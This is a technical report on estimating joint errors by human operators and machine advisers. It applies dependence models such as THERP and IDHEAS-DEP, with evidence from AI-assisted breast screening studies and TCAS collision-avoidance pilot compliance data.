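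THERP also has equations for success, which make success on the second task more likely after success on the first. Applied to right advice, they give b = u(1 − s). Putting both results into the event tree gives

P(error) = q[u + s(1 − u)] + (1 − q)u(1 − s) = u + s(q − u)

This describes an operator who copies the adviser in a share s of cases and otherwise decides alone. When q and u are both 0.05, the result is 0.05 at every THERP level, so the adviser makes no difference. The original example does better because its operator follows right advice more readily than wrong advice. Its b = 0.02 implies s = 0.60, while its a = 0.30 implies s = 0.26, and no single THERP level can represent both.

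### Why the levels do not fit an adviser well

Swain and Guttmann designed the dependence levels mainly for successive actions by one person, although they also applied them to one person checking another. They advise assuming more dependence when tasks are close together in time and space, when the operator regards them as a unit, or when the people involved have similar status, training and responsibilities. A recommendation on the operator's screen is close in time and space to the operator's check whether or not the operator believes it, and an AI adviser has no status or training to compare with the operator's.

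Their tax return example is more helpful. If a taxpayer checks a column of figures by adding it the same way again, the dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding it in the opposite direction lowers the dependence, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. If a customer gives a tax firm false but believable records, the firm cannot detect the error, so the dependence is complete.

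An operator's check depends on the AI's advice if the gauge used for the check takes its reading from the same failed sensor as the AI. The dependence is lower if the operator works out the fault by a different route, like someone checking a sum by adding the column in the opposite direction. Both assessments are judgements, and Swain and Guttmann recommend that analysts use measured conditional probabilities instead wherever they exist.

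### How both can fail together without any influence

Strigini and colleagues give a formula for the probability that the computer and the operator both fail when they work separately. Let m be the probability that the computer fails on a given type of case, and h the probability that the operator fails on it without the computer's advice. Both vary from one type to another. If the two failures are independent within each type, the probability that both fail on a case of that type is m × h. Across all cases, the probability of joint failure is the average of this product, E[mh].

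The averages of m and h are q and u. Their covariance measures whether they tend to be high on the same cases:

cov(m, h) = E[(m − q)(h − u)] = E[mh] − qu

Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = qu + cov(m, h)

Multiplying the two failure probabilities is therefore correct only if the covariance is zero. If the adviser tends to fail on the cases that operators find hard, the covariance is positive and the probability of joint failure is higher than that product.

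Suppose 90% of the plant's faults are easy, and the adviser and the operator each fail on 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each fails on 32% of those. Each then fails on 5% of all faults:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05

The probability that both fail is

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.32² = 0.00036 + 0.01024 = 0.0106

That is more than four times 0.0025, although neither has influenced the other. The covariance accounts for the difference of 0.0081.

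Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, call this kind of relationship static dependence. The first failure does not change the conditions for the second, but it is evidence about them. In the example, a fault has a 10% chance of being hard, but once the adviser has failed on it, the chance is 0.032/0.05, or 64%. The operator's chance of error on such faults is

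w = 0.64 × 0.32 + 0.36 × 0.02 = 0.212

The operator errs on about 4% of the faults that the adviser gets right. The gap between 21% and 4% would appear even if the screen were switched off.

If the control room's faults followed this pattern, *a* would exceed *u* by 0.25, with 0.162 coming from shared difficulty and 0.088 from the advice. Training operators to resist bad advice could then lower *a* to 0.212 at best, not to 0.05.

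There is also a limit to how much dependence shared difficulty alone can produce. If the advice does not influence the operator, the operator's overall error rate stays at u. Joint failure cannot be more common than that, so w cannot exceed u/q. If the adviser were wrong 10% of the time and the operator 5%, w could be no higher than 0.5. Herberger and Boring criticise THERP because its levels do not consistently span the possible values of dependence. In this example, THERP's high level (0.525) and complete level (1) would both be impossible without influence.

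If some of the "hard" faults are much harder than others, the two failures will still be correlated within that group, and the calculation above will understate joint failure. The covariance is difficult to measure, and Strigini and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could estimate it even in mammography, where there is plenty of data on unaided readers.

### When both rely on a faulty reading

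A shared sensor needs a different calculation, because its failure can mislead the adviser and the operator on an otherwise easy fault. Suppose the sensor is wrong in one event in 100, and both always err when it is. If each still fails 5% of the time overall and their other errors are independent, each fails in about 4.04% of the remaining events. The probability of joint failure is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² = 0.0116

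Almost all of this comes from the sensor, so an analyst can learn more from its maintenance records than from choosing a dependence level.

*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes the Electric Power Research Institute's newest method, which uses a similar approach for groups of operator actions. The analyst identifies a mechanism that could make every action in a group fail, such as a shared misreading of the situation, and adds it to the risk model as a separate event. Each action can then fail either on its own or because the shared event occurs. Engineers already model common-cause failures of equipment this way.

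The method's groups contain only operator actions, so an adviser cannot be part of one, but an analyst could enter the sensor failure in the same way. The method also requires a written account of how the mechanism would cause all the failures, so the analyst would have to name the sensor. A peer review in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws but asked for more documentation of the technical basis.

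Thornsbury and colleagues also add a small probability to almost all operator failures after an accident begins, to cover dependencies that the analyst has missed. A similar minimum would be sensible for the probability that the AI adviser and the operator both fail. Without one, a plant could claim a tiny value by asserting that the two fail on different cases.

### IDHEAS-DEP and the first event

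Hamza writes in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that progress on dependence has been slow since THERP. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) describe one of the more detailed alternatives, the NRC's IDHEAS-DEP, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*. In this method, the analyst asks how the first failure changes the conditions for the second.

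The analyst first confirms that two human failure events belong to the same accident sequence, with no relevant human success between them. The method then has three steps:

1. **Predetermination.** The analyst checks whether the events share a function or system, a time period, personnel, a location or a procedure. If they share none of these, they are independent. If a faulty common procedure is likely to cause the first failure and nobody can recover from it before the second, dependence is complete.
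2. **Screening.** For each relationship, the analyst considers specific effects, such as a wrong understanding of the plant, and discounts those that do not apply. Each remaining effect has a low, medium or high probability, Pd.
3. **Detailed analysis.** The analyst recalculates the second HEP with IDHEAS-ECA, using the conditions that the first failure has changed. Analysts who need only a rough figure can stop after screening.

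The screening formula is

HEP = 1 − (1 − P₂) × Π(1 − Pd)

where P₂ is the probability of the second failure on its own.

IDHEAS-DEP defines the first event as a failed human action, so an AI adviser's failure cannot formally be that event. The exception for accidents that begin with an initiating event applies only if people caused that event. A stricter use of the IDHEAS methods would be to treat wrong advice as one of the conditions of the operator's own failure event and run IDHEAS-ECA separately for right and wrong advice.

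The screening values still allow a rough comparison. The adviser and the operator share a function, since both are trying to restore cooling. For a shared function, Pd is 0.05 if the first failure biases the operator towards a wrong strategy, 0.1 if it also makes the situation unfamiliar, and 0.3 if it gives the operator a wrong understanding of the plant. With P₂ = 0.05, these values give a = 0.0975, 0.145 and 0.335. The first equals THERP's low level because the formulas have the same form. The last is close to the example's 0.30 but does not confirm it, because the developers chose the screening values for human failures.

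Kichline and colleagues warn analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without the first failure as dependence. A hard fault is such a condition, so shared difficulty belongs in P₂. For the easy and hard faults above, the analyst should start from w = 0.212. The high value then gives a = 0.448 instead of 0.335.

The method also doesn't lower the probability of error after a success, so b would stay at 0.05. With a = 0.335, the overall probability of error is 0.064, compared with 0.05 without advice. No adviser could appear helpful under this rule, because wrong advice raises the error rate and right advice never lowers it. Cheng and colleagues provide a precedent for lowering b, since their network reduces the probability of a second failure when the first action succeeds, but both actions in their case study are human.

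### Judging before seeing the advice

The order in which the operator sees the evidence and the advice affects how much the advice influences the operator, but not the causes of error they share. Strigini and colleagues describe two procedures for reading X-rays. In one, the reader makes a decision from the films, then reviews it after seeing the computer's marks. In the other, the reader sees the films and the marks together, which is faster but may bias the reader. They doubt that readers will keep to the first procedure unless the equipment enforces it. In the control room, the computer could withhold its recommendation until the operator has entered a choice.

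Suppose it does, with the same mix of easy and hard faults, and that every error is a choice of the wrong action. The operator and the adviser are both wrong in 1.06% of events. Because there are only two actions, they then agree, and nothing prompts a second look. They disagree in another 7.88% of events, half of them because the operator is wrong. If the operator resolves four out of five disagreements correctly, the overall probability of error is

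0.0106 + 0.2 × 0.0788 = 0.026

If the operator settles disagreements no better than chance, the result is 0.05, the same as without an adviser. Settling every disagreement correctly would reduce it only to 0.0106. The first judgement also leaves less time to settle a disagreement. An operator who spends 10 of the 15 available minutes on it has 5 left. The operator may still abandon an independent first judgement, as the pathologists who gave up correct answers did.

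Giving the operator and the adviser separate sensors removes a different cause of dependence. In the sensor example, the probability of joint failure would fall from 0.0116 to 0.0025 if the two sensors failed independently, but separate sensors would not make a hard fault easier to diagnose. They might also reduce the advice's influence on the operator by providing a reading that contradicts it. Kichline and colleagues allow analysts to discount a wrong understanding of the plant if diverse cues could correct it. The pilots' response to the false engine-fire alert shows that an analyst would need evidence that operators look at those cues.

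Reducing the dependence caused by shared difficulty requires changing the adviser. Suppose designers replace the adviser with one that fails on 7% of easy faults but only 2% of hard ones. The overall error rate rises from 5% to 6.5%, but if the advice does not influence operators, the probability of joint failure falls from 0.0106 to 0.0019. That advantage shrinks if operators tend to follow advice, because the new adviser gives them more wrong recommendations on faults they would have diagnosed correctly. Once wrong advice misleads more than about 37% of the operators who would otherwise have been right, the new adviser causes more joint failures than the old one.

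## Estimating joint human and machine error in breast screening

The control room example is invented, so an analyst can separate shared difficulty from the influence of advice only by choosing the numbers. Breast screening provides real measurements because readers can judge the same X-rays with and without a computer's output.

### How computer-aided detection works

A mammogram is a set of X-rays, usually two views of each breast. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks a digital copy to show features that might indicate cancer, but it does not recommend a recall. Its marks are meant only to draw the attention of the reader, typically a radiologist, to features they might otherwise miss.

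The computer misses a cancer if it places no marks or marks only areas without cancer. q is the share of cancers the computer misses, a is the share of those missed cancers that the reader also fails to recall, and b is the share of correctly marked cancers that the reader fails to recall.

### The parallel and sequential models

In the parallel model described by Strigini and colleagues, either the reader or the computer has to notice the cancer, and the reader then has to classify it correctly. Let m and h be the probabilities that the computer and the reader overlook a cancer, and c the probability that the reader misclassifies one that either of them has noticed. If these failures are independent,

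P(missed) = mh + (1 − mh)c

With invented values of m = 0.10, h = 0.15 and c = 0.10, the reader and computer together miss 0.015 + 0.985 × 0.10 = 11.4% of cancers. The reader alone misses 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 23.5%, so the computer more than halves the misses. If some cancers are hard for both to notice, the analyst adds the covariance to mh.

Strigini and colleagues gave up the model because they doubted that data on unaided readers would apply to readers using a computer, or that noticing and classifying were separate stages. The model would have been convenient because hospitals have plenty of data on unaided readers.

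Later evidence supported these doubts. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) quotes a reader who said of one case, "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". She thought the feature did not look like a mass, but decided she would probably recall the woman because the computer had marked it. *Computer Aided Detection* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues) describes the same effect in 5,839 reports on 59 cancers. Readers were more likely to judge a lesion malignant when the computer had marked it, and less likely to detect an unmarked cancer or consider it malignant. The marks therefore influenced classification, which the parallel model leaves to the reader alone.

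The reports also showed that about 13.5% of the decisions to recall women with cancer were due to a feature other than the cancer. A trial that records only whether a woman was recalled counts these decisions as successes.

The sequential model uses the reader's error rates after a computer success and after a computer failure, instead of the two stages. The general error formula uses these rates too, but the sequential model has separate rates for each class of case. Strigini and colleagues used the model to predict how an illustrative trial result would change in routine screening, where difficult cancers are less common. The values of q, a and b below follow from their figures for easy and difficult cancers.

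| | Trial | Routine screening |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult cancers, as a share of all cancers | 20% | 10% |
| Computer misses (q) | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Reader misses after a computer miss (a) | 60.8% | 46.4% |
| Reader misses after a correct mark (b) | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| All cancers missed | 23.5% | 18.9% |

The value of a falls by 14 percentage points even though readers behave the same way. This is because difficult cancers, which readers also tend to miss, make up a larger share of the computer's misses in the trial than in routine screening. An analyst who corrected q for routine screening but kept the trial's overall a and b would predict that 22.1% of cancers go undetected, instead of 18.9%.

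The trial would also exaggerate the benefit of a better computer. If designers cut the computer's misses on difficult cancers by a factor of ten, the overall miss rate would fall by 3.7 percentage points in the trial but by only 1.8 in routine screening. Both predictions assume that readers react to the computer the same way in both settings, which may not be true because cancers are far more common in trials.

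### Fifty readers, with and without the marks

Paul Taylor and colleagues ran a trial of a CAD product called R2 ImageChecker for Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme. Fifty readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without the computer's marks. They did the two readings in random order, at least a week apart. The trial found that the marks had no significant effect on the share of cancers recalled (sensitivity) or the share of healthy women not recalled (specificity).

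In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues sorted the same decisions by whether the computer had been right.

| Cases | Reader errors with marks | Reader errors without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| Cancers the computer missed | 59.4% | 57.1% |
| All cancers | 24.2% | 24.7% |
| Healthy women, no marks | 9.7% | 15.5% |
| Healthy women, false marks | 20.0% | 18.9% |
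| All healthy women | 18.2% | 18.3% |

For missed cancers, a is 0.594 and b is 0.124. Readers who could not see the marks missed 57.1% of the cancers that the computer got wrong, so w, the error rate without advice on these cases, is 0.571. The marks account for only 2.3 points of a, and that difference is small enough to be due to chance. Without the second reading, the 47-point gap between a and b could have been mistaken for severe automation bias.

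The break-even formula is misleading here for the same reason. It treats the whole gap between a and b as an effect of the marks. With u = 0.247, the formula implies that the computer stops helping when it misses more than 26% of cancers, close to the 25% or so that it actually missed. In the paired readings, however, correct marks prevented 1.6 errors per 100 cancers and the computer's misses added 2.3, which puts the break-even point at about 40%. This figure is very rough because neither effect was statistically significant.

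The parallel model can greatly underestimate the miss rate, as it does in the same data. If the computer and the unaided readers had missed cancers independently, about 6% of cancers would have been missed by both. The observed figure was 14.3%. This would also have been the overall miss rate if readers had recalled every correctly marked cancer and otherwise decided as they did alone. The actual rate was 24.2%, because readers still failed to recall many cancers that the computer had marked.

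The marks influenced individual decisions. When the computer was right about a cancer, 147 decisions were wrong without the marks and right with them, and 113 were the reverse. When it was wrong, 73 decisions improved and 89 got worse. The difference between right and wrong output was statistically significant, but many of the changes were probably random, since experts often disagree with their own earlier readings. Counting only the 89 harmful changes would suggest that wrong output misled readers in 12% of cases, but subtracting the 73 beneficial ones leaves about 2%. The pathology experiment's 38 reversals may also include random changes.

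In the separate event tree for needless recalls, q is 0.82 because the computer placed false marks on about 82% of healthy cases. The values of a and b are 0.200 and 0.097. The largest effect in the trial was on the remaining 18%, where the absence of marks reduced needless recalls from 15.5% to 9.7%. Readers seem to have taken a blank result as reassurance, which would be dangerous if the computer had missed a cancer.

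### A test set with many computer misses

The trial included too few unmarked cancers to measure that danger. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore assembled 60 new cases. Thirty were cancers, and the computer had missed 20 of them. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the cases with the computer's output and recalled only 52% of the cancers. This result was so low that the researchers added an unplanned comparison group of 19 other readers, who judged the same cases without the computer.

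| Computer output | Cancers | Recalled with output | Recalled without output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| No marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

For the 20 cancers that the computer missed, these figures give *a* ≈ 0.61 and *w* ≈ 0.43. The difference is 18 percentage points, compared with 2.3 in the larger trial.

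Six experienced readers reviewed the cancers with their locations shown, and Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Without those six, sensitivity was 61% with the computer and 73% without it. Readers recalled 33% of the cancers the computer left unmarked when they used it, and 54% of the same cancers when they did not. The difference remained statistically significant, so invisible cancers do not explain it.

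A difference between the two groups of readers is harder to rule out, because nobody assigned them at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with the computer were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The group with the computer also did worse on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped, and recalled fewer healthy women (10% against 14%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but we would expect both if that group was more reluctant to recall anyone. If this reluctance lowered recall by nine percentage points for every kind of cancer, the computer would account for only four of the 13 points lost on wrongly marked cancers and 16 of the 25 lost on unmarked ones.

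The readers' earlier experience with the computer may also have mattered. In the earlier trial it had missed at most about a third of the cancers in each set, and nobody told the readers that it would now miss two-thirds. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards, and four of those thought the proportion of missed cancers had not changed. The result may therefore show how readers respond when a familiar system suddenly gets worse, rather than how they use one that performs consistently.

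Other studies make a real effect more plausible. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi and colleagues describe an experiment by Taplin and colleagues in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms both with and without a computer. The radiologists were less likely to identify a visible cancer as cancer when the computer had not marked it. Because the same radiologists read under both conditions, differences between groups of radiologists cannot explain the result. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues varied the accuracy of the marks shown to seven radiologists. The radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas when the marks were less accurate, which is evidence against treating *a* as fixed when *q* changes.

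### Help for weaker readers and harm for stronger ones

The negligible average effect in the 50-reader trial could mean that the computer made little difference to anyone, or that it helped some readers and harmed others. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) looked for the second pattern. They scored each reader's performance without the computer as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 1. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the computer. They then used regression to estimate how the computer's effect varied with both measures.

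The 44 readers with lower scores found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers when they used the computer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six highest-scoring readers recalled about 40% of the 15 difficult cancers without the computer and found 14.5 percentage points fewer with it (interval 3.4 to 25.7). By the paper's count, the computer correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but four of the difficult ones, so it gave the strongest readers little help with the difficult cancers, where they might have used it.

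Povyakalo and colleagues attribute the negligible average effect to help and harm cancelling out. Converting the percentages back into readings suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Out of nearly 3,000 readings of cancers, the help added about 32 recalls and the harm removed about 13. Even without the harm, average sensitivity would have risen by only about one percentage point.

The evidence of harm to strong readers is uncertain because it rests on so few readings. The researchers also chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects appeared, which tends to exaggerate differences. Some readers may have scored highly without the computer partly through luck, and they would probably have done worse on another reading anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this unlikely to matter much, because a reader's score had no significant correlation with the share of cancers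 found. A stronger test would rank readers on one set of mammograms and measure the computer's effect on another.

An analyst should therefore not assign a higher a to expert readers on this evidence alone, particularly as newer evidence points the other way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign standard categories of suspicion (BI-RADS) to mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers erred more often than very experienced ones after wrong suggestions. After correct suggestions, the error rates were 20% for inexperienced readers and 18% for very experienced ones.

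These two results need not conflict, because they concern different errors. Povyakalo and colleagues counted the cancers that readers missed when using a tool that marks features, while Dratsch and colleagues counted the wrong categories that readers chose after seeing an explicit suggestion. The Dratsch experiment gives values of a and b for that task, but every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there is no unaided error rate to compare them with.

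### Reader studies of current AI

AI systems can now judge a whole mammogram, so a screening programme can use one in place of a human first reader. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. The study included 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. Four second readers saw annotations from either an AI or a radiologist and could accept, dismiss or add to them.

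The paper's table of first and second readings nearly gives the conditional probabilities. When the first reader had missed a cancer, the second reader also missed it in 32 of 52 readings, so a is 0.62. When the first reader had found the cancer, the second reader dismissed it in 13 of 316 readings, so b is 0.04. The second reader kept 201 of the first reader's 394 false alarms and added 55 in the 998 readings that the first reader had correctly called normal, so for false alarms a is 0.51 and b is 0.055.

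The table combines AI and human first readers, but the paper's abstract describes all 13 dismissed cancers as ones the AI had found. If so, b for AI advice is about twice the combined figure, since the AI was the first reader in about half the readings. The study has no second readings without annotations, so it cannot show how much of the 0.62 is due to influence. In the 50-reader trial, a was similar, at 0.59, and almost all of it came from cancers that readers missed anyway.

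Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers treated the AI differently from a colleague. After allowing for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI, mainly because second readers rejected more of its false alarms. Second readers also corrected a first-reader error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether an AI or a radiologist had made the first reading, compared with 13.6% when they did not. An analyst therefore cannot take the value of a for an AI adviser from data on ordinary double reading. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI first (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

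Wrong advice can also change how a reader manages a patient without changing the diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw deliberately wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. This figure is conditional on wrong advice, but it is not *a*, which would also include management errors by trainees who chose the wrong category.

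### What large screening studies can and cannot provide

The largest recent studies took place in working screening programmes, where readers see few cancers and their decisions affect patients. These studies provide better evidence on overall performance than any laboratory experiment, but much less evidence on the conditional probabilities.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI. The AI tagged mammograms it classified as clearly normal before the radiologist read them, and raised an alert if the radiologist judged a mammogram normal that it had classified as highly suspicious. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with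 the AI and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was no higher with the AI.

The alerts appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. To estimate b, an analyst would also need to know how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer. Estimating a is difficult for the same reason. Radiologists using the AI found 20 cancers in examinations it had tagged as normal, but the number they missed is unknown. The value of a would be 0.5 if later diagnoses revealed 20 more cancers and 0.9 if they revealed 180 more.

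PRAIM offers an indirect comparison, because the AI also assessed the mammograms of women in the control group without showing the results to their radiologists. Among examinations the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 12.9 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group and 23.3 in the control group. The "normal" tag could have made radiologists less careful, although they recalled slightly more of these women in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000, against 10.8), and carelessness would not be expected to raise recalls. The comparison rests on only 45 cancers and does not adjust for differences between the groups, so it gives a reason to investigate *a* but not an estimate of it.

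Sweden's MASAI trial avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI highlighted suspicious findings, and its risk score determined how many people read each mammogram. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, examinations with the highest risk score had two readers and the rest had one.

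*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results, including interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so AI-supported screening met the trial's test for being no worse (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups (epocrates, *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*).

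MASAI therefore gives an overall miss rate of 19.5% with AI support, compared with 26.2% under double reading. Many combinations of a and b fit the 19.5%. If the AI missed 10% of cancers, a could be 0.80 with b at 0.128, or 0.50 with b at 0.161. If a new version halved the AI's misses and readers behaved as before, the overall miss rate would be 16.2% with the first pair and 17.8% with the second. The 26.2% comes from double reading, so it is not u for a single unaided reader, and comparing it with the 19.5% combines the effect of the advice with that of using fewer human readers.

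To find a and b, researchers would need to sort all the cancers, including those diagnosed later, by whether the AI had flagged them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* did part of this with Norwegian data. A newer version of an AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% for the older version, but the figure for interval cancers hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The AI had improved mainly on cancers that readers were already finding, as in Strigini and colleagues' example of improvement on easy cases. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, in which case no AI could have flagged all of them.

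Measuring w in a working programme requires readers who cannot see the AI's output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes such a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI considered a mammogram suspicious, the case went to a consensus discussion. Following up the women whom all three considered healthy could show how often the radiologists and the AI miss the same cancers without influencing each other. A comparison with readers who do see the AI's output would show how seeing it affects a.

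## Modelling pilot response to collision-avoidance advisories

When a collision-avoidance system advises a pilot to climb or descend, radar shows within seconds what the aircraft did. Screening programmes, by contrast, have trouble counting the cancers that both the computer and the radiologist missed, because doctors may not find them until much later. Aviation analysts combine the radar records with simulations to estimate how much the system reduces the risk of collision when some pilots do not follow its advice.

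### How TCAS II and ACAS X choose an advisory

Large passenger aircraft must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which tracks nearby aircraft and gives a traffic alert if one comes close, so the pilots can look for it. If a collision seems imminent, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to change or limit the aircraft's vertical speed, such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". According to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, only an Airbus system connects TCAS to the autopilot, so on other aircraft the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

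Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* how TCAS chooses an advisory. It projects both aircraft forward at their current velocities. If they would pass too close, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the mildest advisory in that direction that achieves a set minimum separation, which is 400 feet in their example. Stopping the climb would not achieve this, and descending at 2,500 feet per minute would be more than necessary, so TCAS advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute.

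If both aircraft have TCAS, the unit that selects its direction first sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so that the aircraft move apart.

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, chooses advisories using a table of penalties instead of a set of rules. Its designers calculate the table in advance by working backwards from possible collisions, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in the table. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) reports that, in simulation, replacing TCAS with the airliner version, ACAS Xa, made near mid-air collisions about 20% less likely.

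Both systems are algorithmic advisers, but neither is a language model. They do not learn in use, and their logic changes only when engineers install a new version.

### The standard pilot

To compare advisories, TCAS needs a prediction of how the pilot will respond. ICAO's standard model gives a delay before the pilot starts the manoeuvre and an acceleration towards the required vertical speed, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* lists these values:

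| Advisory | Delay | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 seconds | 0.25g |
| Later, normal | 2.5 seconds | 0.25g |
| Later, reversing direction or increasing the rate | 2.5 seconds | 0.35g |

Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The standard pilot waits five seconds and takes another 3.1 seconds to reach that rate. The aircraft is about 460 feet lower 25 seconds after the advisory. If the pilot starts five seconds late, the aircraft is about 335 feet lower, which is less than the 400 feet in the earlier example.

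### Calculating the risk ratio

The risk ratio is the probability of a collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Analysts usually count near mid-air collisions instead, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally:

Risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

A ratio below 1 means that the system reduces risk. The equivalent for the invented control room is 0.034/0.05 = 0.68.

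Analysts start with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they are close together. Katz and colleagues describe models based on nine months of US radar tracks. A computer generates encounters from the model and runs each one with and without the collision-avoidance system, and a simulated pilot responds to any advisory. Because near collisions are rare, analysts generate extra dangerous encounters and then give them less weight in the result.

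In the simulations cited by Katz and colleagues, TCAS reduced risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 0.125) if one aircraft had it, and by a factor of about 62 (a risk ratio of 0.016) if both had it and both responded.

These ratios include any near collisions that the advice causes. An analyst can also compare the two runs of an encounter to see whether the advisory prevented a near collision or caused one. Breast-screening researchers have to approximate this comparison with a second reading or a second group of readers.

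### What pilots do

Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, analysed radar records of 80,955 US encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. The advised rate is 1,500 feet per minute, so this is a lenient test, but only 56% of pilots passed it. When the advisory reversed the aircraft's existing climb or descent, 29% complied, and only 7% did so when the reversal came during an approach to parallel runways.

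*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses 12 months of European radar data to score pilots' responses eight seconds after the first advisory. Its strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed. The thresholds come from guidance that IATA, the airlines' trade association, helped to write for airlines that check responses using recordings from their own aircraft, a practice called flight-data monitoring. The adjusted method allows for a five-second reaction time, the limit on acceleration and the aircraft's vertical speed when the advisory appeared.

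| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Adjusted method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |
| Advisories scored | 1,032 | 894 |

The methods disagree most about opposite responses. If a climbing aircraft receives an advisory to level off and is still climbing eight seconds later, the strict method can count the response as opposite even if the pilot has begun to slow the climb, while the adjusted method does so only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction. The adjusted total leaves out 135 level-off advisories, but this does not explain the gap, because a breakdown that includes them gives almost the same percentages.

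Pilots complied late with 86 (11%) of the 803 advisories still active after 12 seconds. They were responding weakly or not at all at eight seconds but complying by 12. Nearly all 86 were advisories to level off. Pilots who had not responded to a climb or descend advisory by eight seconds rarely did so later. In the 41 such cases where the advisory was still active at 12 seconds, 36 pilots had still not responded, four had moved the wrong way and one had responded weakly. These timings are approximate because the radar data updated only every four seconds.

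A pilot can ignore an advisory without making a mistake. US crews are allowed to do so if they can see the other aircraft and stay safely clear of it. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US advisories occurred between aircraft already separated by the standard 500 feet. TCAS also has no information about air traffic control clearances or the pilots' intentions, so it may advise a crew to level off when they were about to do so anyway. An analyst therefore cannot use the 44% non-compliance rate among US pilots as an HEP for near collisions.

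### The pilot models behind ACAS X

In early work towards ACAS X, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer replaced the fixed delay with a probability in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*. A pilot who has not yet responded to the first advisory has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond in each second. The average delay is still five seconds, but about a third of pilots have not started after five seconds and 13% after ten. When the advisory changes, the chance is one in four per second, which gives an average delay of three seconds.

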